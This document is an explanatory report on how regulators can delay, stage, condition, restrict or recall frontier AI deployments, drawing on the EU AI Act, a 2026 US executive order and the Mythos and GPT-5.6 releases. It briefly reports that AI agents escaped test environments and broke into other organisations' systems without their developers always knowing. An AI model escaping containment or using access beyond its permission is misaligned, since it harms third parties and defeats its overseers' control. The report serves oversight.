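# Graded regulatory powers over AI deployment, from evidence requests to recall

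## What a regulator can do between yes and no

A public authority may have to judge whether an advanced AI model is safe enough for people to use, either before a company releases it or in the months afterwards. The authority can accept the release or veto it, which bars the company from deploying the model at all. It may also have graded powers, which limit or condition a deployment without refusing it outright. With these powers, it can ask for more evidence, limit the first release to a small group, attach conditions, make the company's promises legally binding, or restrict or recall a model that people already use.

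Few governments have these powers in working order. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026 and found relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment in fewer than 30% of them. It warns against treating the sample as a ranking.

### The safety case

In many recent proposals, the regulator judges a safety case, which is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry was the first to use safety cases formally, in 1965, and the method has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

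*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most capable general models, divides a safety case into four parts. The objectives set out what the developer has to show, the arguments lead to that conclusion, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope defines the circumstances in which the conclusion holds, including who can use the model and how. The developer has to argue that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so a collection of test results or a checklist of good practice is not enough.

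The simplest argument that a model is safe to release is that it lacks a dangerous ability. A developer tests whether its model can carry out serious cyberattacks, finds that it cannot, and concludes that releasing it will not give anyone that ability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recounts that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published a sketch of a cyber safety case with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Once a model can carry out such attacks, its developer has to argue instead that safeguards and limits on access keep the risk down, which is harder to prove and leaves the regulator more to doubt.

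The regulator then decides whether the argument holds for the stated scope, at a level of risk fixed beforehand. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets that level as an acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that they apply them unevenly. At Meta, a dangerous capability can stop a release, while at Anthropic and OpenAI it triggers stronger safeguards. A regulator without its own threshold therefore judges each developer by that developer's standard.

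A regulator's response to a flawed safety case can depend on where the case fails. If the evidence is thin, the regulator can ask for more tests. If the argument holds for release to a few hundred vetted security specialists but not to the whole public, the regulator can approve the smaller release. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) includes similar options in its proposal for a release gate, a point at which regulators would authorise potentially high-risk models. If the tests were unconvincing, regulators could require more tests, more safeguards around the deployment, or further training on different data. Refusal is appropriate only when no change in scope or safeguards would make the argument hold.

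A regulator has reason not to rely too heavily on a safety case. Engineers devised safety cases for mature technical systems, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that no safety case can rule out a risk nobody has thought of, so a well-made one may create a false sense of safety. The regulator may therefore need to correct even a justified approval later, when people already depend on the model.

### Why a developer may not believe a refusal

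A threat is credible if whoever makes it would still find it worth carrying out when the time came. A regulator's threat to refuse a leading developer's flagship model looks doubtful by that standard. Belfield observed in 2024 that the most capable systems take months to train and use a large part of a company's computing power, so even the few companies able to build them do so only once or twice a year. He expected the cost of a training run to reach billions of dollars and then tens of billions. Most of that money has been spent by the time a safety case reaches the regulator. A refusal would strand the investment, keep the model from customers who want it and, if rival countries carry on, leave domestic industry with weaker tools.

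Governments do take this drawback of refusal seriously. In May 2026 President Trump called off the signing of a draft executive order that would have required a 90-day review before release. The Next Web reported that he was worried it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". A government unwilling to make every developer wait three months seems unlikely to stop a national champion from releasing its best product. This inference is only moderately strong, because it rests on a single administration, and that administration soon acted forcefully enough to suggest that refusal is still possible. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that by 9 July it had required Anthropic, a leading American developer, to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

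Doubt that a regulator will refuse approval matters because a developer that expects approval has less reason to spend months on a stronger safety case. Whether milder measures are a more believable threat is a separate question that depends on how each one works.

### Before release or after it

Under prior approval, a developer may not release an AI system until the regulator agrees. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this approval regulation and take three American regulators as models. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and its manufacture separately. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from preclinical research through clinical trials, review and monitoring after sale. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another licence to run it. In all three fields, the company must demonstrate safety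 first. Mark and Scher think an American version for AI would probably survive a court challenge. They also think that Congress would have to pass a new law for it and that agency procedure may prove too slow for the technology.

In an after-the-fact regime, a company may release AI systems without first persuading the regulator, and may continue until the regulator tells it to stop. The regulator monitors the market, collects information and intervenes when it finds a problem. This shifts the burden of proof from the company to the regulator, which must justify making the company stop.

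Three regulatory systems come up repeatedly below. Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose models, a company can put a model on the market without asking permission, and the authorities may step in later. China requires prior approval for services open to the public, which providers obtain by completing a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. Since June 2026, the United States has run a formally voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government early access to their most capable models.

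### The main authorities

In the EU, the authority is the European Commission, the Union's executive. JD Supra's legal briefing *The EU AI Act* explains that the Commission alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and that it does so through its AI Office. The AI Office is a function of the Commission and has no separate legal standing. Every reference to the Office is a reference to the Commission, according to the definition in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website's *Article 92*.

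The heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under the legal definition reproduced in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, a systemic risk is specific to high-impact capabilities and significantly affects the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because they harm such things as public health, safety and fundamental rights. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other firms build on the model. The Commission's powers to evaluate models and request measures came into force on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them.

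Responsibilities are more scattered in the United States. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June, makes the director of the National Security Agency, the signals intelligence service, responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Section 3(c) provides that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit.

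The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside expert able to catch mistakes. Outsiders also could not read the detailed terms, because the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

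A small centre in NIST, the Commerce Department's standards institute, does much of the technical testing. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. It tests models before and after release under agreements with the large developers, often in versions with reduced or no safeguards. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

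CAISSI has limited influence. It can tell the government what a model is capable of, but its agreements with developers give it no power to refuse a release. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, the centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

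Congress may still change this. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported on 1 December that it was still unclear what form any effort on AI would take.

### The measures, from mildest to strictest

The European entries in the last column of the table come from the AI Act. The entry on requests for information follows the summary on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, and the tests for ordered measures come from the Commission's *Article 93* page.

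| Measure | What it stops | How reversible it is | What the regulator must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence request:** the regulator asks for documents, tests or access to the model | Nothing directly, though under prior approval the release waits for the answer | Ends with the answer; the lost time does not come back | In the EU, the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and the deadline |
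| **Staged release:** a small group gets the model first and access widens in steps | Use by anyone outside the current group | Easy to widen, harder to narrow once people have access | Nothing in the US scheme, where developers volunteer; under prior approval, that the safety case does not yet cover wider access |
| **Conditions and ordered mitigations:** permission holds only while the developer meets stated requirements, or the regulator orders new safeguards | Deployment without those safeguards | The regulator can lift or tighten them; the developer cannot recover the cost of retraining | In the EU, for ordered mitigations, a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk after an evaluation |
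| **Binding commitments:** a company offers promises and the authority makes them legally binding in place of a finding of infringement | The conduct that the company promises to give up | Hold until they expire or the authority changes them | That the promises meet its concern; it need not prove an infringement |
| **Restriction:** a limit on where, to whom or with which functions a company may offer the model | Supply to some places, customers or uses | The regulator can lift it, but customers may have moved on | In the EU, that the step is "necessary and appropriate" |
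| **Withdrawal:** the company stops further supply | New supply; existing copies go on working | Supply can resume | In the EU, the same test as for restriction |
| **Recall:** the company takes back or disables copies that users already have | Existing use | Access can return, but users bear the disruption | In the EU, the same test as for restriction |
| **Veto:** the company may not deploy the model at all | All deployment | The developer can come back with a better case | Under prior approval, that the developer has not shown the model to be safe enough |

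Two instruments can each span several of these rows. A consent order is the American form of a negotiated settlement, in which the company accepts binding duties and pays penalties if it breaches them. Interim measures are urgent, temporary orders that an authority makes before it has finally established an infringement, and they may impose any of the limits above.

The ranking is rough. An evidence request that lasts six months can burden a developer more than a restriction on one risky function, and a recall may upset more people than a veto because some may have already built businesses on the model. The line between withdrawal and recall also depends on how the company distributes the model. If it runs on the developer's own servers, users hold no copies, so switching it off both withdraws and recalls it. If the model has open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download and run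 without the developer, the company can stop offering the file but has no sure way of reaching the copies already in circulation.

The European legal tests do not get steadily stricter as the measures get more severe. Article 93 ties an order for mitigations to an evaluation that has raised a serious concern, while restriction, withdrawal and recall need only meet the general requirement that the step be necessary and appropriate. Even so, a recall may not be easier to obtain, because it is hard to defend as necessary when a milder measure would do.

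The power in the same row can also have opposite effects in the two kinds of regime. Under prior approval, a developer that receives an evidence request loses sales every day until the regulator is satisfied, so it has every reason to answer quickly and in full. The risk is a de facto refusal, in which the regulator keeps a product off the market by delaying or not answering the application, without ever deciding to refuse it. Under after-the-fact regulation, the model stays on sale while the regulator waits for an answer, so the developer gains by being slow. Legislators can borrow from prior approval by adding a standstill, a legal duty not to release while a review is running.

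The effect of access limits changes in a similar way once a model has been released. A developer with nothing on the market gains from permission to serve a hundred vetted customers, and it will work to earn permission for the next hundred. The same limit on a model with millions of users is a restriction, and all the excluded customers will side with the developer in the dispute. Before release, a regulator can make conditions a requirement for entering the market, but afterward it has to add them to a running service and justify the interruption.

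The difference between regulators that act before and after deployment is widest at the bottom of the table. A regulator with prior approval can veto a model by declining to sign, since the developer has to wait until it does. A regulator that acts after deployment must instead order a withdrawal, and a recall where users hold copies, and defend both orders against a company that is already earning money from the model.

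## Asking for more evidence, and when delay amounts to refusal

A regulator that doubts a safety case can begin by asking for more evidence, which takes little effort and doesn't commit it to further action. For general-purpose models in the EU, the Commission can move from informal talks to a formal request and then to testing the model. The model stays on sale throughout.

### From informal talks to the model's weights

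The European Commission starts with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and developers discuss how the developers assess and reduce risks. The Commission's document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says the formal powers are for cases that the dialogues do not settle.

Until August 2026 the AI Office could only hold talks with developers, who decided whether to give access to their models, and the results were uneven. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in March that some smaller developers had been forthcoming, while an official described the larger ones as hesitant to share information. By May the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, the model behind that spring's debate over AI and cybersecurity, and still had no access to it, according to The Decoder's *The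 EU wants to regulate AI*. OpenAI had offered access to its own cyber model unprompted. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Anthropic later offered Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Article 91 of the AI Act makes supplying evidence a legal duty rather than a matter of goodwill. The European Commission may demand the documentation that developers must already keep under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under the text published by the Commission, the developer must supply the information by the deadline in the request, and the request must state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a developer's behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request if it shows why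 it needs the information.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model under Article 92 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before the Commission requests access to the model. The Commission can request this access through an API, which lets other software send queries to the model, or through other technical means, including the source code.

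The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) spells out how deep this access can go. Evaluators who have only an API see the model's answers after any filters have acted on them. Article 2 of the regulation also allows access to:

- the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour, which evaluators can use to test a version without its usual safeguards;
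- the source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the state of the system during a conversation, which evaluators may inspect and modify;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read those logs would learn which weaknesses the evaluators were looking for and could prepare the model for the same questions. The Commission's decision must specify the means, components and time limit of the access. It may also set minimum speeds and capacity, so that a developer cannot formally comply by providing a connection too slow to use.

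The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with the developer, or with any other developer, over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer may object to an expert if it gives reasons. The Commission may struggle to find enough experts. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety.

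All the deadlines in these provisions bind the developer. Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 sets a date by which the Commission must reach a conclusion, or requires the developer to hold a model back while the Commission reviews the evidence and tests the model.

### The first requests

The best-supported date for the AI Office's first use of Article 91 is 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the office, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The legal briefing site Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late for the first batch. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that the Commission had already sent requests to more than 30 companies. The Commission's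 statement of 1 September, carried in The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), confirms the number but doesn't give a sending date. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had posted about the requests on LinkedIn the weekend before that statement, which may explain Mondaq's later date.

The questions fell into two groups. Mondaq reports that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission asked them for the summary and for an account of how they comply with EU copyright law. The other set concerned safety and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv,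 the Commission wanted to know:

- how the developer protects its models and buildings, including against theft by people or by other AI systems;
- what access it gives to outside evaluators, and what it does about their safety recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not sent the safety questions to every developer, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. She did not name the recipients then. In October she confirmed to the news agency dpa that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

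Mätzler notes that the documents were titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of EU law, a company may lawfully leave a simple request unanswered and risks a fine only if it replies misleadingly. Mondaq describes such an arrangement for some AI systems that the office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, Article 91 provides that the developer "shall supply the information requested", so an answer was mandatory despite the title.

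Virkkunen said that every company replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*. The AI Office was still analysing the answers when she spoke to Portuguese journalists on a visit that began on 9 November, eleven weeks after the requests went out. The answers are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how candid they were.

The Commission had meanwhile sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. Over the summer both companies had disclosed that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were involved and what the companies had changed afterwards. Both companies had filed the incident reports that the Act requires, but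 Virkkunen said the reports did not give the Commission a complete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, she added that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and that companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. Questions are useful here because they can prompt a company to look for incidents it has not noticed, but its answers will still omit any it fails to find.

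The legal status of the inquiry is not entirely clear. In October, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies, and noted that lawyers contest the Act's reach. Three weeks later, Virkkunen still said that investigations could follow the requests for information, so the Commission had probably not opened formal proceedings. A model's release date can also matter. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, developers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the Act.

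Little of substance had followed by early December, and the Commission had announced no evaluation of a model under Article 92. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the AI Office briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work on 16 November. The Commission also sent new requests to Google, Apple and Meta on 2 December about apps that produce fake nude images. But The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) shows that it sent them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and asked about what the companies' services carried.

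### How a review clock stops

A regulator with the power of prior approval normally has to decide within a time limit, and the clock stops while evidence is missing. The details of these rules determine who bears the burden of a request for more evidence.

In EU merger review, the Commission has 25 working days for a first examination and another 90 if it opens an in-depth investigation. Both periods can be longer, for instance when the companies offer concessions. A request for information does not by itself suspend the review period. If a merging company does not answer fully by the deadline, the Commission can demand the information by formal decision, which suspends the period from the missed deadline until the complete answer arrives.

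The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more freedom to pause its review deadline. Many medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, counting only the days when its reviewers have the file. If they need more information, they can put the submission on hold. If the maker doesn't answer in full within 180 days, the FDA treats the submission as withdrawn.

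The European Medicines Agency allows up to 210 days for the scientific assessment of a new medicine, not counting the time the company spends answering questions. Its committee normally sends one list of questions around day 120 and, if issues remain, another around day 180. Companies usually get up to three months to answer the first list and one month to answer the second, and they can ask for more time.

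The FDA's official count of review days for a 510(k) submission can be much shorter than the time that actually passes, because it excludes the time the maker takes to respond to requests. Suppose the FDA asks for additional tests on day 60, the maker uses the full 180 days to run them, and the agency clears the device 30 days later. The process takes 270 days, of which only 90 appear in the official count.

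| Event | Days on the official clock | Days elapsed |
|---|---:|---:|
| The maker submits the file | 0 | 0 |
| The FDA asks for more tests and stops the clock | 60 | 60 |
| The maker answers in full | 60 | 240 |
| The FDA decides | 90 | 270 |

The FDA has met its 90-day goal, even though the maker has waited nine months. If the tests had taken only 20 days, the maker would have waited 110 days, but the official figure would have been the same. Neither number shows whether the maker was slow or the agency asked for a study that nobody could finish sooner.

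For an AI developer, nine months could take up most of a model's commercial life. Belfield estimates that the leading companies train a top model once or twice a year, so a successor might be ready before the review ended. A review period that suits a medical device, which may sell for a decade, can therefore amount to a refusal when a regulator applies it to a frontier model.

The clock puts pressure on the applicant only because all three systems include a standstill. Companies may not complete a merger that falls under the EU rules before the Commission clears it, and makers may not sell the device or the medicine before authorisation. Without the standstill, the applicant in the example could sell its product throughout the 270 days.

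General-purpose models in the EU are in that position, so a request under Article 91 cannot by itself amount to a refusal, however long the exchange lasts. A similar exchange under the Digital Services Act began in March 2024, when the Commission asked Microsoft about risks from the generative AI features of its search engine Bing. The European Commission's *Commission compels Microsoft to provide information under the Digital Services Act* (2024) shows that the Commission had to follow up in May with a binding request, due on 27 May, 74 days after the first letter. Neither request obliged Microsoft to switch the features off. The American early-access period of up to 30 days is not a standstill either, because developers enter it voluntarily.

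Lawmakers who add a standstill could limit it to new systemic-risk models and start it when the developer submits a complete safety case. They could also borrow the merger rule, so that the standstill period is paused only if the developer misses a deadline for answering the regulator's questions. The regulator could then not prolong the standstill merely by asking another question.

### Bard and Meta AI: waiting without a legal duty to wait

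In two cases under European privacy law, companies held back their products even though no standstill obligation required them to. The Irish Data Protection Commission leads the supervision of many large American technology companies under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they have their European headquarters in Ireland.

Google planned to launch Bard, its chatbot at the time, in the EU in June 2023. In the week of the planned launch, the Irish authority said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor the privacy risk assessment it expected. Google postponed the launch and released Bard in the EU on 13 July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. It also agreed to report back after three months of operation. The missing evidence was easy to identify, and the delay lasted about a month.

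Meta's pause was longer. In June 2024 the Irish authority asked it to delay training its models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in Europe. Meta agreed, but said that without these posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate version of its assistant, Meta AI, so it would not launch it there yet. The law was unsettled on whether a company's "legitimate interest" could justify such training without asking each user for consent, and this was the point in dispute. The Irish authority put questions about AI training to the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, and the board issued an opinion in December. Meta launched a limited assistant in March 2025, about nine months after the pause began, and started training on European posts in late May.

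The authority issued no decision banning either product. It could apply pressure because the GDPR allows it to prohibit the use of personal data and to impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. Google and Meta both delayed launching to settle the matter first, rather than risk an order against a running service.

An information request can therefore delay a product even without a standstill, if it arrives before launch and the company fears what the regulator might do afterwards. The same could happen under the AI Act if the Commission questioned a developer about an unreleased model, because the Commission can now order urgent interim measures. The August 2026 requests were a much weaker test of this, because most of the companies' revenue-earning models were already on sale.

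Meta's case also shows how hard it is for outsiders to classify a delay. Meta could attribute its absence from Europe to a regulator's request, while the regulator could point out that it had asked for a pause in training and had never forbidden the assistant. The version Meta released in March 2025 had not been trained on European users' data, which suggests that Meta could have launched earlier without the disputed data and that the nine-month absence was partly a commercial choice.

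### Telling a real request from a disguised refusal

Officials who want to block a product from the market without saying so can keep asking questions. Their letters may look like a careful regulator's, but four features help distinguish the two.

In a genuine request for evidence, the regulator asks a specific question, states the threshold the answer must meet, and sets a deadline for both sides. If a regulator asks a developer for "further assurance on cyber risk", the developer cannot know when it has complied, and the regulator can reject any reply. The regulator could instead ask for the results of 50 specified attack tasks by 1 March, and commit to approving the release within 20 working days if the model completes no more than two with its safeguards on. The developer may think the limit too strict, but it can run the tests, and it can challenge the regulator if approval does not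 follow.

Article 91 requires the Commission to specify what it wants and by when, but not to set a threshold, say what would satisfy it or promise a decision by any date. These omissions do limited harm while the model stays on sale. If lawmakers added a standstill to the article without filling these gaps, the Commission could hold back a model for months without telling the developer what was missing.

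European courts check whether a regulator demanding information has adequately explained why it wants it. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a Commission decision demanding information from the cement maker HeidelbergCement because the reasons given were too vague and generic to show what infringement the Commission suspected. That was a competition case, but a developer facing an unfocused demand under the AI Act could rely on similar reasoning.

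There is also reason to suspect that a delay amounts to refusal when each complete answer brings a new question that the regulator could have asked at the start, or when the regulator approves a rival's similar product on less evidence. Neither sign is conclusive. In AI, a good answer may reveal a capability that nobody had thought to test, which justifies another question. Delay is hardest to judge when the authority gives no explanation, as with Apple's long wait for approval of its AI features in China.

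### What delay buys and how to limit it

The best argument for allowing a regulator to delay a deployment is that it can get information this way with little effort. The developer has the test results, the logs and the engineers, and an office with 40 people working on safety cannot match those resources. A developer whose model is waiting for approval will want to share what it knows. A short delay is also easier to reverse than a mistaken approval. The argument is strongest when the regulator can say what it expects to learn, because it can then weigh the value of the answer against the weeks lost.

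A regulator that merely waits gives no reasons. The developer cannot tell what to repair, so the delay need not make the model any safer, and without a decision there may be nothing to appeal. Delay also burdens companies unevenly, since a company with other products can survive six months that would ruin a start-up. Officials who delay avoid responsibility for a refusal they would have to defend in public, which makes delay especially tempting when their evidence is weak.

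A time limit is the simplest remedy for delay, but regulators and companies can shift the delay to a stage the limit doesn't cover. In EU merger cases, they often spend months discussing a draft notification before the official 25-day review begins. An AI regulator could similarly postpone the start of its review by refusing to accept a safety case as complete. A useful limit would therefore also cover the time the regulator has to decide whether the safety case is complete.

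Deemed approval goes further by treating an application as granted if the authority misses its deadline. EU merger law has such a rule, so the authority cannot block a merger by failing to decide. A similar rule for AI could allow a dangerous model to be released because an understaffed regulator ran out of time. It would also encourage developers to submit thousands of pages in the hope that the regulator could not read them all before the deadline. The risk is smaller if the deadline is suspended while answers are missing, but the regulator still needs enough staff to read what it receives.

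A developer could also go to court over the silence. Under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an applicant must first call on the institution to act. If the institution has not defined its position within two months, the applicant has another two months to bring a case. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act allows a court to compel agency action "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In both systems, the court will normally require the authority to make a decision without dictating what it should be. By then a frontier model may be out of date, so litigation is more useful for correcting a regulator's habits than for getting a particular model released. It is even less useful to a developer answering questions under Article 91 of the AI Act, because the developer has not applied for approval and so cannot claim that one is overdue.

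Lawmakers who find deemed approval too dangerous can instead treat a missed deadline as a refusal. Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, if an institution fails to reply in time to an applicant's final request, the request counts as refused and the applicant can challenge the refusal in court. A similar rule for AI would keep an unexamined model off the market while letting its developer appeal. If the developer did appeal, the regulator would have to defend in court a refusal it had never explained, so it would have a strong incentive to decide before the deadline.

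## Limiting who gets access first

A staged release lets the regulator learn from real use of a model while a mistake can affect only a few people. Delaying the release instead prevents everyone from using the model, including the people best placed to find its faults.

### How to build a stage

The designer of each stage must decide who gets access, which functions to enable, what to monitor, and which results would move the model to the next stage or back to an earlier one. The table shows example decisions for a hypothetical model with strong cyber abilities.

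| | First stage | Second stage | General release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who gets in** | 20 vetted security organisations | 10,000 customers, drawn at random from a waiting list | Anyone |
| **Functions on** | Finding software flaws and testing attacks on isolated systems | Ordinary functions; the model refuses to write attacks | As in the second stage |
| **Monitoring** | The developer logs every session and reports weekly | Automatic flags, with people checking a sample | Automatic flags and incident reports |
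| **Opens the next stage** | Hired attackers fail to get past the public version's safeguards in 1,000 set attempts | No serious incident in 3 million sessions | |
| **Sends it back** | A user's account is stolen, or a user attacks a real system | Someone finds a reliable way past the safeguards | One serious incident that the developer cannot quickly prevent from recurring |

The first group gets dangerous functions that the public never will, because its members need them for defensive work. Widening access can therefore involve adding safeguards when new users join.

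A stage can also give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos, its model for finding and exploiting software flaws, and on 2 June it raised the number to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that Mythos had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Such a head start should last until the affected companies have repaired the flaws, even if the model behaves well in the meantime.

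### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the day Anthropic widened access to Mythos. The order's 30 days of early government access were a compromise between the 90 days in an abandoned draft and the 14 days that technology companies wanted, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*.

The order gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process that sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and to design the voluntary framework for developers. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the government's early access comes with protections for trade secrets and against leaks. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who then get the model before any broad release.

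This is an incomplete outline of a staged release. Mondaq notes that the order has no criteria for choosing the partners. The order also sets no conditions for moving a model from the partners to the public.

The order says it does not create a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have created one, because he would have needed either a new law from Congress or an existing statute, which the order does not invoke. The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and the government kept its existing powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company had to withdraw them from the public.

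Developers that stay out of the voluntary scheme could also be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts, Levi and colleagues warn. The benchmark's secrecy adds to the pressure to join. As hightechir points out in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a developer can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had its next flagship model ready before the agencies had finished the framework. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked the company to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before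 its release. Its source attributed the request to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

The limited preview began on 26 June, reportedly with about 20 organisations, although OpenAI's statement mentioned only "a small group of trusted partners". The government considered the customers one by one. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI shared names with officials, who gave feedback, and more customers were due to join the following week.

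OpenAI kept safeguards on even for this group. In higher-risk cases, a larger model reviewed the conversation and could withhold the answer. The company said it had used 700,000 hours of processor time to attack its own system and would add two weeks of human testing before general release. It also said that Sol, the strongest version, had found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but had not produced a working attack. On that basis, OpenAI placed Sol below the "critical" cyber threshold in its own safety rules.

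CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. In Axios' *Scoop*, a source said on 7 July that the administration had given the company a green light. OpenAI released all three versions of GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official disputed that the administration had given a green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

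The official was probably right legally, since the executive order gave nobody the power to stop the launch. But OpenAI had reason to treat the request as more than advice, because the Commerce Department had forced a competitor's models off the market two weeks earlier. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls that action an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

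OpenAI complied but said that this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". It presented the preview as a short-term step towards broader availability. Altman had told staff much the same in a memo. In early June he had said the executive order "gets the balance right", so he seems to have been objecting to officials approving customers without settled rules.

The preview had an admission procedure and close monitoring. But neither OpenAI nor the government published what result would allow a general release or what kind of incident would end the preview. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-5.6 passed a test or officials just became comfortable with it.

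### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the framework in early August, and an official confirmed this to the press without giving details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House went through the document with large technology companies on 4 August.

Outsiders know about the policy's scope only through leaks. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it covers the best closed models from American developers and exempts open-weight ones. *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (The Blaze, 2026), relaying an Axios report, adds that the models under review are kept in secure environments and that the developer's own employees can make only limited use of them during the 30 days. If so, the first stage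 can slow a company's internal work as well as its sales.

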